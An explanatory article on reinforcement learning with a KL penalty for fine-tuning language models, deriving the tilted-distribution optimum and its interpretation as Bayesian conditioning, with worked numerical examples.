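# KL-regularized reinforcement learning as Bayesian conditioning of a pretrained language model

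## What is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty fine-tunes a language model to produce outputs that earn a higher score, while penalising it for drifting from what it was before this training began. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity from information theory. Variations on this method have turned text predictors into chat assistants and, more recently, into models that work through problems in mathematics and programming. The underlying optimisation problem has an exact solution with the same form as Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for updating beliefs on evidence.

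### Outputs and their probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Generating a reply means drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the model draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of the successive draws:

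π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

If a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" 80% of the time, and stops there in half of those cases, the complete output "Paris" has probability 0.4.

The theory of KL-penalised training mostly leaves out this token-by-token process. It fixes a prompt and treats the model as one very large distribution over complete outputs. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) fine-tuned GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In the paper's style experiments, the model wrote continuations of 24 tokens, which allows more than 10¹¹² different continuations, far too many to list. But it is easy to sample an output and to compute the probability of any given one, and training needs little else.

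The base model, π0, is the model before reinforcement learning. The policy, π, is the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The term fits a little oddly here because there is hardly any environment to act in. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the policy receives a prompt and writes a reply, the reply gets a score, and the episode ends.

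### Where the score comes from

That score is the reward, a number r(y) for each output. It usually comes from one of two places.

A reward model is a second neural network that learns to predict human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine replies to the same prompt. They then trained the network to score replies so that the difference between two scores matches the log odds that a labeler prefers one reply to the other. A gap of 1.1 means odds of about three to one. Because the odds depend only on the gap, adding a constant to every score leaves them unchanged. The rankings were noisy, with labelers agreeing with each other about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the labelers' choices with about 72% accuracy. Reinforcement learning with this kind of reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

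A verifier is a program that marks an output correct (1) or incorrect (0). *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models, gives typical examples. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the program compares the last number in the reply with the known answer. For a prompt that sets a constraint, it checks whether the reply satisfies it. *Tulu 3* named training with these rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier doesn't rely on a learned model of human preferences, which could be wrong, but it checks only what it is programmed to check, such as the last number in a GSM8K reply.

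### Learning from scored samples

The policy has to move toward high-reward outputs even though no one can enumerate them, and even though a verifier is just code, with no slope for an optimiser to follow. Policy gradient methods get around both difficulties. They sample some outputs, score them, and adjust the network's weights so that the high scorers become likelier and the low scorers less likely. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the basic version under the name REINFORCE and showed that its weight changes point along the gradient of expected reward. For a sampled output y, the change is proportional to

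(r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y)

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction in weight space that makes y likelier, and b is a baseline, roughly the score one would have expected anyway. Outputs that beat the baseline gain probability. (The baseline leaves the average update alone and makes it less noisy.) Notice that the policy learns only from outputs it actually samples. A brilliant answer that never comes up in training never gets reinforced.

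Most practical methods differ in how they estimate the baseline and how much they let one update change the policy. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), long the standard choice, limits the size of each update and trains a separate network, often as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a verifier gives two of eight answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the rewards contribute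 nothing to the update.

### KL divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of each outcome's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

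It is not symmetric, and the asymmetry matters a good deal for everything that follows. Suppose the prompt is "Name a primary colour", and the policy has developed a strong taste for one answer:

| Output | Base model π0 | Policy π | ln(π/π0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.673 |
| blue | 0.25 | 0.01 | −3.219 |
| yellow | 0.25 | 0.01 | −3.219 |

Averaging over the policy's own samples gives

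KL(π ‖ π0) = 0.98 × 0.673 − 0.02 × 3.219 ≈ 0.60 nats.

Averaging over the base model's samples, with the signs reversed, gives

KL(π0 ‖ π) = −0.50 × 0.673 + 0.50 × 3.219 ≈ 1.27 nats.

Both sums contain the same gaps between the two models but weight them differently. The policy hardly ever answers "blue" or "yellow", so the gaps on those answers add little to an average over its own outputs. The base model gives one of those answers half the time, so the same gaps add much more to an average over the base model's outputs.

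The reverse KL averages over the policy's samples, and the forward KL averages over the other distribution's samples. If the policy in the example always answers "red", the reverse KL is only ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. The reverse KL therefore penalizes a policy fairly lightly for abandoning outputs. It penalizes a policy much more heavily for favoring outputs that the base model rarely produces. If the policy always gave an answer with a base probability of one in a billion, the reverse KL would be nearly 21 nats, and if that base probability were exactly zero, the reverse KL would be infinite.

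### The objective

The standard penalty is the reverse KL from the policy to the base model, and the quantity that training tries to maximise is

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

where E[r] is the average reward over the policy's outputs. The first term pulls the policy toward whatever scores well. On its own it would be satisfied by a policy that produces the single best-scoring output forever. The second term charges for distance from the base model, and β sets the price per nat.

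Suppose "red" gets a reward of 1 and the other two colours get 0. The base model has J = 0.5, since it answers "red" half the time and has no penalty. The lopsided policy in the table has an expected reward of 0.98 and a penalty of 0.60β. Its J is 0.92 at β = 0.1, well above the base model's, but only 0.38 at β = 1, which is below it. The two policies have equal J when β is about 0.81.

Since the KL term is itself an average over the policy's samples, the two terms can be merged. That is how Ziegler and colleagues wrote it, as ordinary reinforcement learning on a modified reward:

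R(y) = r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π0(y) )

The penalty lowers the score of an output that the policy has made more likely than it was under the pretrained model, and raises the score of an output that the policy has made less likely. At β = 0.1, for example, "blue" rarely appears, but when it does it scores 0.32 despite its reward of zero. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) points out that the exact divergence can't be computed because there are far too many possible sequences to sum over, so training code uses the formula to estimate it from sampled outputs, adding up the log ratios token by token.

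Only the size of β relative to the reward matters, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. *Tulu 3* gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and tried values of β from 0.1 down to 0.001 on GSM8K. On a 0-to-1 reward scale, those are equivalent to 0.01 down to 0.0001, which is a light penalty. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a chosen level, which was 10 nats in their experiment on cheerful continuations. Over 24 tokens, that comes to 0.42 nats per token, which means that a typical token in the policy's output was about one and a half times as likely as it had been before training.

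### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty was in use before chat assistants. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) borrowed it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. Their prior was a frozen copy of a small network that composed melodies, and their reward came from rules of music theory. They also applied the method to a network that generated molecules. Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model and replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model. Using 5,000 human comparisons, they produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then used the same objective for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter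 InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. GRPO and RLVR followed in 2024, both with a KL term in their published objectives. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reasoning models trained with GRPO, and by the end of 2025 Shah and colleagues had called RLVR the dominant paradigm for improving the reasoning of language models.

The reference policy is the model from which the KL penalty measures distance. In the theory, this is the base model, but in practice it is often a model that has already had a fair amount of further training. For example, Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that people had written, and then measured drift from that supervised model rather than from the raw text predictor.

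### Counting successes: pass@k

With a verifier, the average reward is just the fraction of samples that are correct. That number hides something, because a model that solves a problem one time in twenty is in a very different position from a model that never solves it. The usual way to tell them apart is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples for each problem, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones, and computing

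pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-sized subsets that contain no correct answer. For a problem on which 10 of 200 samples are correct, pass@1 is 0.05, pass@10 is about 0.41 and pass@100 is above 0.99.

The gap can be just as wide on a real benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that Codex, their code-writing model, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The best sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied the outputs are, rose with k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Variety helps at large k because a hundred near-copies of the same wrong answer are no more useful than one.

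### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule revises the probabilities of hypotheses when evidence arrives. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The revised probabilities are the posterior.

The base model from the earlier example answers "red", "blue" or "yellow" with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Suppose it gives one answer, which we don't hear, to a listener who nods at "red" 20% of the time, at "blue" 80% and at "yellow" 40%. If the listener nods, we can work out how likely each answer is. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, and dividing by their sum, 0.40, gives 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. "Blue" is now more likely than "red", but "red" is still plausible, partly because it was the most likely answer to begin with.

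Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising the KL-penalised objective J is a Bayesian inference problem with the base model as the prior. Their central claim is that the policy that maximises J is the base model updated on the reward as if the reward were evidence, even though a reward is not obviously a probability of anything.

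## Why is the optimum a reweighted copy of the base model?

The policy that maximises J has an explicit formula:

p(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The optimum, called the tilted distribution, is computed by multiplying the base model's probability for each output by exp(reward/β), then dividing by Z, the sum of all those products, so that the new probabilities add up to one. High-reward outputs gain probability relative to low-reward ones, and a smaller β makes this effect stronger. The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so each prompt has its own Z.

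### The proof

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the result with a few lines of algebra and no calculus. Start by taking logarithms of the formula for p:

ln p(y) = ln π0(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z

Solve this for the reward:

r(y) = β · [ ln p(y) − ln π0(y) + ln Z ]

Now let q be any distribution over outputs, whether or not a neural network could represent it. Its score on the KL-penalised objective is

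J(q) = Σ q(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln q(y) + β · ln π0(y) ]

Substitute the expression for r(y), and the two terms in ln π0(y) cancel:

J(q) = Σ q(y) · β · [ ln Z + ln p(y) − ln q(y) ]

Since ln Z is the same for every output, it comes out of the sum. What remains is minus the KL divergence from q to p:

J(q) = β · [ ln Z − KL(q ‖ p) ]

Now q appears only in the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. (This follows from the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, applied to x = p(y)/q(y) and averaged over q.) So p scores β · ln Z, and every other distribution q scores lower by β · KL(q ‖ p), which makes p the unique optimal policy.

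The result is much older than language models. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same identity under the name "Gibbs variational principle", after the nineteenth-century physicist. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces the exponential form through statistical physics and the control theory work of Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and says that work on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

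The identity also covers policies that can't match p exactly, which matters because a network with a fixed architecture can represent only some distributions. Since β and ln Z don't depend on the policy, ranking any set of policies by J is the same as ranking them by how close they are to p in reverse KL, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as imitating p. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, state that the direction in weight space that raises J fastest is also the one that lowers KL(π ‖ p) fastest.

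The KL penalty in the objective measures the policy's distance from the base model, while the KL divergence in the identity measures its distance from the target p. Training drives only the second toward zero.

### What the proof assumes

The normalizing constant Z has to be finite. Dymetman notes that it always is if there are finitely many outputs or if the reward has an upper limit. A verifier's rewards never exceed 1, so Z is finite. With a reward model, Z is also finite as long as replies have a maximum length, because there are then finitely many possible replies.

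Without such limits, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose a base model has one possible reply of each length n, with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the reward is one point per token. At β = 1, a policy that always writes the n-token reply gets a reward of n and a penalty of n · ln 2, or about 0.69n. Its J is about 0.31n, which grows without limit as n increases, so no policy is optimal. At β = 2, the penalty grows faster than the reward, Z is finite (about 4.7), and an optimal policy exists.

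The other condition concerns the base model's support, the set of outputs it gives a probability above zero. If π0(y) = 0, then p(y) = 0 no matter how large the reward is, because the formula multiplies the reward's exponential by π0(y). The penalty has the same effect, since it becomes infinite if the trained model gives any such output a probability above zero.

Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so the optimum can favour outputs that the base model would almost never write. An output with a base probability of one in a billion needs a reward advantage of about 21β to become as likely as one that the base model almost always produces. At β = 0.05, that is about one point.

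Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimum, because it multiplies all the products, and their sum Z, by the same factor. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as a lemma and uses it to derive a training method that skips reinforcement learning.

### An example with four outputs

Suppose the prompt asks for a name for a new bakery, and the base model has only four answers.

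| Output | Base model | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bakery | 0.60 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Daily Bread | 0.30 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Flour Power | 0.09 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Rye Smile | 0.01 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

At β = 1, a reward of 0, 1 or 2 multiplies an output's probability by 1, 2.72 or 7.39. Multiplying each name's base probability by its factor gives 0.600, 0.815, 0.245 and 0.074. These add up to Z = 1.734, and dividing each by Z gives the target distribution. "Rye Smile" has the highest reward but is still the least likely name, because its base probability was only 1%. At β = 0.25, the factors are 1, 55 and 2,981, and "Rye Smile" becomes the most likely name.

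The identity holds for these numbers. At β = 0.25, Z is 51.7, so the highest possible J is 0.25 × ln 51.7, or 0.986. A policy that always answers "Rye Smile" earns the full reward of 2, but its divergence from the base model is ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Its J is therefore 0.849, which is 0.138 below the maximum. The divergence from this policy to the target is −ln 0.577, or 0.551 nats, and multiplying it by β also gives 0.138. At β = 1, the same policy has a J of −2.61, far below the base model's 0.41.

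### The log-odds formula

Z is a sum over every possible output, so for a real language model no one can compute it exactly. Comparing two outputs avoids the problem, because Z cancels when one probability is divided by the other. GX-Chen and colleagues write the result in logarithms:

ln( p(y₁)/p(y₂) ) = ln( π0(y₁)/π0(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

The log-odds between two outputs under the target are their log-odds under the base model plus their difference in reward divided by β. For "Rye Smile" against "The Bakery", the prior log-odds are ln(0.01/0.60), or −4.09, and the reward difference is 2. At β = 1 the reward term adds 2, which makes the odds about eight to one against "Rye Smile". At β = 0.25 it adds 8, which makes them about fifty to one in its favour. The two names are equally likely at β = 0.49, where 2/β equals 4.09.

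GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two groups of good outputs. One group had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference policy. The other had a reward of 1.0 but was rarer, with a log probability of −5.95. The formula predicts a tie at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy switched from favoring the first group to favoring the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

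Because the target depends exponentially on reward divided by β, a small β makes it extremely sensitive to small differences in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two outputs that are equally likely under the reference policy but have rewards that differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the higher-reward output is more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other under the target, even though a learned reward model can easily be off by 0.1.

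When two outputs have equal rewards, β doesn't affect their relative probability. "Daily Bread" is 3.3 times as likely as "Flour Power" under the base model, and this ratio is the same at every β. A later section covers the large effects this has on the diversity of a trained model's outputs.

The exponential itself comes from the logarithm in the reverse KL. With a different penalty, the optimum is still built from the base model and the rewards, but the weights change. GX-Chen and colleagues work out the case of a forward KL penalty, KL(π0 ‖ π), where the optimum on the base model's support is

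β · π0(y) / (Λ − r(y))

and Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the bakery names at β = 1, this penalty would give "Rye Smile" a probability of 33%, compared with 4% under the reverse KL. The forward KL charges much less for producing a rare output too often.

### The closest distribution with a given reward

The tilted distributions for different values of β form a curve, called an exponential family, that starts at the base model. Dymetman labels its points by λ = 1/β, so that λ = 0 is the base model, positive values tilt toward high reward, and negative values tilt away from it. Increasing λ raises the mean reward unless every output has the same reward.

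Many distributions off the curve have the same mean reward as p, but p is closer to the base model than any of them, as measured by KL(q ‖ π0). A distribution with the same mean reward and a smaller divergence would have a higher J than p, which is impossible because p maximizes J.

Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, studied this kind of problem in general and called the closest member of a set the I-projection. The comparison is with dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane: the base model is the point, the distributions with a given mean reward make up the plane, and the tilted distribution is where the perpendicular lands. KL divergence plays the part of squared distance, and there is even a version of Pythagoras' theorem. For any q with the same mean reward as p,

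KL(q ‖ π0) = KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ π0)

In the bakery example at β = 1, the target has a mean reward of about 0.70 and is 0.15 nats from the base model. A policy that answers "Daily Bread" about 70% of the time and "The Bakery" otherwise earns the same reward, but its divergence from the base model is 0.38 nats. The extra 0.23 nats is exactly its divergence from p. (Csiszár warns against trusting the geometric picture too far, since KL divergence isn't a true distance.)

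The same reasoning works with a fixed limit on KL in place of a fixed reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, maximise reward under a hard cap on the divergence, with no penalty term. They get the same tilted distribution, and the cap determines β. When Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats, they were in effect choosing a point on the curve by its divergence.

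Let V be the variance of the reward over the base model's outputs. When λ is small, the optimum stays close to the base model. Its mean reward is higher by about λV, and its KL divergence from the base model is about λ²V/2 nats, so the gain in reward is roughly √(2V · KL). For the bakery names, V is 0.26. At β = 1, this formula predicts a gain of 0.28, and the actual gain is 0.29.

Korbak and colleagues mention a pattern of this shape that their Bayesian account did not yet explain: mean reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The approximation explains this only partly, because it describes the exact optimum at small tilts, but the pattern held throughout training, when policies may be neither optimal nor close to where they started.

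### When every output is right or wrong

With a verifier, the rewards are all 0 or 1, and the whole picture depends on a single property of the base model: its success rate on the prompt, A. Dymetman works out the closed forms. The normaliser is Z = 1 − A + A · exp(1/β), and the success rate of the tilted distribution is

μ = A · exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A · exp(1/β))

This is simpler in terms of odds. The tilt multiplies the odds of success, A/(1 − A), by exp(1/β). The KL cost of reaching a success rate μ is

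KL(p ‖ π0) = μ · ln(μ/A) + (1 − μ) · ln( (1 − μ)/(1 − A) )

One can also run the calculation backwards, by picking a success rate and solving for β:

β = 1 / [ ln( μ/(1 − μ) ) − ln( A/(1 − A) ) ]

Dymetman does this for a target of 90% and base success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The table adds a weaker base model and the KL divergences.

| Base success rate A | β for 90% success | KL cost at 90% success (nats) | KL cost at 100% success, −ln A (nats) |
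|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0.15 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | about 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | infinite | 0 | 0.11 |

A model that already succeeds 90% of the time needs no tilt, so its β is infinite. The others need quite different values of β to reach 90%. Using the same β for all of them gives very different success rates. At β = 0.25, the odds of success go up by a factor of 55, which raises a success rate of 10% to 86%, but 1% only to 36% and 0.1% only to 5%.

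Two laboratories that train different base models at the same β are therefore running different experiments. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate instead, estimating A by running the verifier on a batch of base-model samples, and computing β from the two. The problem also arises within a single training run, because A differs from prompt to prompt, so the same β sets a high target on easy problems and a low one on hard problems.

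### The limit of a vanishing penalty

As β shrinks toward zero, the success rate of the tilted distribution approaches 1, and the distribution approaches the filtered model:

p*(y) = π0(y)/A if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

This distribution is the base model conditioned on the answer being correct. You could sample from it by repeatedly drawing answers from the base model and discarding any that the verifier rejects. The correct answers keep their relative probabilities. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Conditioning removes the replies with curses and leaves the rest in their original proportions.

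If a base model is right with probability A and we keep only its correct answers, each becomes 1/A times as likely, so the filtered model's divergence from the base model is exactly −ln A. For a base model that is right one time in a hundred, the divergence is only 4.61 nats. Over an answer of a thousand tokens, that is less than 0.005 nats per token, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' model for cheerful continuations diverged by about 0.42 nats per token.

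The optimum approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero, but at β = 0 the filtered model is only one of many optima. Without a penalty, every policy that is always correct scores 1, including one that always repeats the same correct answer. Dymetman gives a toy example with five outputs, of which three are correct and have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. The filtered model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.69 nats. A policy that always produces the output with base probability 0.10 has a divergence of 2.30 nats. At β = 0.1, J is 0.93 for the filtered model and 0.77 for the repetitive policy. At β = 0.001, the scores are 0.999 and 0.998. The filtered model scores higher for every positive β, but as β shrinks the difference becomes too small to detect in noisy training.

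The forward KL between the filtered model and the tilted distribution, KL(p* ‖ p), shrinks to zero as β does. The reverse KL is infinite at every positive β, because the tilted distribution gives some probability to wrong answers and the filtered model gives them none. The same is true of any ordinary language model, so methods that train directly toward the filtered model need a different divergence as their loss.

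There is some experimental evidence that training towards the perfect policy closest to the original model reduces forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on two image tasks, recognising clothes and judging whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so there were many ways to be perfect. Supervised training on labels drawn from the perfect distribution closest to the original network, which is the filtered model, made the network forget less about clothes than reinforcement learning did, while supervised training on an arbitrary set of correct labels made it forget more. The network had only three layers, though, and the closest distribution was easy to compute, which it isn't for a language model.

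The penalties that people use with verifiers are often so light that the exact optimum is practically the filtered model. The strongest penalty that *Tulu 3* tried on GSM8K corresponds to β = 0.01 on a 0-to-1 reward scale, which multiplies the odds of success by exp(100), or about 10⁴³. The optimal model would almost always solve a problem that the starting model solves once in a trillion attempts. But a training run that samples a few dozen answers to that problem will almost certainly not produce a correct one.

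## In what sense is this Bayesian inference?

The tilted distribution multiplies each output's prior probability by a weight and rescales, as Bayes' rule does. But the weight in Bayes' rule is a likelihood, the probability of some evidence given that output. The weight exp(r(y)/β) isn't a probability, since it exceeds 1 for any positive reward, and it isn't obvious what the evidence would be. Control as inference, a line of work in control theory and reinforcement learning, deals with both problems by adding an imaginary observation.

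### The optimality variable

The imaginary observation is a variable O that equals 1 if an output is "optimal" and 0 if it isn't. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account of this device, and Korbak and colleagues apply it to language models. If r_max is the highest possible reward, the definition is

p(O = 1 | y) = exp( (r(y) − r_max)/β )

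The best outputs get a probability of 1 and the others get less. (Both works use the simpler form exp(r) and assume that rewards are never positive. Levine notes that subtracting the maximum makes any reward with an upper limit satisfy this.)

Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | O = 1) = π0(y) · exp( (r(y) − r_max)/β ) / p(O = 1)

The constant r_max cancels, like any constant added to every reward, and leaves the tilted distribution.

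For the bakery names at β = 1, O works like the nodding listener from the first section, who always nods at "Rye Smile", nods at each of "Daily Bread" and "Flour Power" 37% of the time, and at "The Bakery" 14% of the time. If the base model proposes a name we don't hear and the listener nods, the probabilities of the four names are the target probabilities in the earlier table.

With a verifier, the listener accepts every correct answer and accepts each wrong answer with probability exp(−1/β), which is 1.8% at β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, so does this probability, and the posterior approaches the filtered model.

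For some rewards, the observation describes a real property of the text. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, O = 1 means that the text is inoffensive, and the target is the base model conditioned on writing inoffensive text.

### The training objective as a lower bound

Variational inference is a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to compute. It searches a manageable family of distributions for the member with the smallest reverse KL to the posterior. KL-penalised training is an instance of this, where the family is the set of distributions that the neural network can represent.

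Korbak and colleagues show this by starting from the probability that an output of the base model would be optimal. For any policy π that gives every output some probability,

ln p(O = 1) = ln Σ π0(y) · p(O = 1 | y)

= ln Σ π(y) · [ π0(y) · p(O = 1 | y) / π(y) ]

≥ Σ π(y) · ln[ π0(y) · p(O = 1 | y) / π(y) ]

= J(π)/β − r_max/β

The second line multiplies and divides by π(y), which turns the sum into an average over the policy's outputs. The third follows by Jensen's inequality, since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The last line substitutes (r(y) − r_max)/β for ln p(O = 1 | y) and combines the remaining terms into −KL(π ‖ π0).

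Statisticians call ln p(O = 1) the log evidence and the expression that bounds it from below the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The training objective divided by β is the ELBO plus r_max/β, which doesn't depend on the policy. The log evidence exceeds the ELBO by KL(π ‖ p), the divergence from the policy to the target. For the bakery names at β = 1, the log evidence is −1.45 and the base model's ELBO is −1.59, so the base model starts 0.14 nats from the target. Perfect training would reduce this divergence to zero.

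### From control theory to language models

Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, studied how to steer a system that random noise pushes around. One of the examples is a drunken spider on its way home, which can take a short route over a narrow bridge or a long one around a lake. Kappen showed that, for a certain class of such problems, the lowest achievable expected cost is

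−λ · ln( average of exp(−cost/λ) over the paths of the unsteered system )

where λ depends on the noise and on how expensive steering is. With cost as negative reward and β in place of λ, this is −β · ln Z, which is the optimal policy's score with the sign reversed.

Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* considers systems that move in discrete steps. The controller changes the probabilities of the next step directly, and the KL divergence from the uncontrolled probabilities is added to its loss. The optimal controller multiplies each uncontrolled probability by exp(−v), where v is the lowest expected total loss from the next state onward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Text generation fits this description well because the state is the text so far and the base model's next-token probabilities are the uncontrolled ones.

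In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey used similar mathematics for the reverse problem of inferring a cost function from behaviour, such as the imperfect hovering of a simulated helicopter. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar published work on control and reinforcement learning by approximate inference in 2012, and Levine's 2018 tutorial explained the whole approach using optimality variables. Korbak and colleagues applied it to language models in 2022.

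### One token at a time

The target is a distribution over complete outputs, but a language model has to choose one token at a time, before it knows how the output will end. Its correct next-token probabilities follow from a recursion that runs backward from the end of the output. Let s be the text so far and st the same text with the token t added. For a complete output, define the soft value V(s) as its reward. (V no longer stands for variance.) For an unfinished one,

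V(s) = β · ln Σ π0(t | s) · exp( V(st)/β )

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The target's next-token probabilities are then

p(t | s) = π0(t | s) · exp( (V(st) − V(s))/β )

This is Bayes' rule applied to a single token. It multiplies the base model's probability for the token by a factor that depends on how much the token raises or lowers the soft value of the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along an output gives the output's probability under the tilted distribution, because the intermediate soft values cancel, leaving only the final reward minus β · ln Z, the soft value of the empty text.

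Suppose the prompt is "Name an exotic fruit" and the base model writes two tokens. The first is "dragon" 80% of the time and "passion" 20%. After "dragon", the model writes "fruit" 10% of the time and "fly" 90%. After "passion", it writes "fruit" 90% of the time and "flower" 10%. A verifier gives a reward of 1 for a fruit and 0 for anything else, and β is 0.25.

| Output | Reward | Base model | Target | Each token weighted by its immediate reward |
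|---|---|---|---|---|
| dragonfruit | 1 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| dragonfly | 0 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| passionfruit | 1 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| passionflower | 0 | 0.02 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |

The soft value is 0.46 after "dragon", 0.97 after "passion" and 0.68 before either. The target therefore lowers the probability of "dragon" from 80% to 34%, although the verifier does not penalize the token itself. The probability falls because the base model usually follows "dragon" with "fly".

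The last column shows the policy that results from reweighting each token only by the reward that arrives with it. The first token earns no reward, so "dragon" stays at 80% and only the second token's probabilities change. This policy is right 89% of the time, compared with 95% for the target. Both fruits earn the same reward, so "passionfruit" should also remain 2.25 times as likely as "dragonfruit", but it ends up less than a third as likely.

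The soft value is the best J available from a given point in the text onward, when the policy can improve the remaining tokens but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. It therefore differs from the expected reward when the base model finishes the word, which is 0.1 after "dragon" and 0.9 after "passion". After "dragon", the optimal policy writes "fruit" 86% of the time and incurs a penalty of 0.40, so the soft value is 0.46.

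### When the environment answers at random

In plain text generation, adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. All the randomness comes from the policy, so conditioning on O = 1 changes only the probabilities that training can change. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that this does not hold for agents, which are language models that act over several steps and receive replies from tools or users. For example, the policy cannot control whether a search engine times out.

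For example, an agent that arranges hotel rooms can either book a room outright, for a reward of 0.8, or bid for a better one. A bid succeeds half the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise earns 0. The base model books outright half the time and bids the other half, for an average reward of 0.65. β is 0.1.

Naive conditioning treats the whole episode, including the hotel's reply, as one output and multiplies its probability by exp(r/β). Booking gets a weight of exp(8), about 2,981. Bidding gets the average of exp(10) and exp(0), about 11,014, almost all of it from the bids that succeed. The posterior probability of bidding is 79%. This is the correct probability that the agent bid, given that things went well, but it is a bad policy because bids almost always succeed under the posterior, while actual bids still fail half the time. An agent that bids 79% of the time earns an average of only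 0.56, less than the base model.

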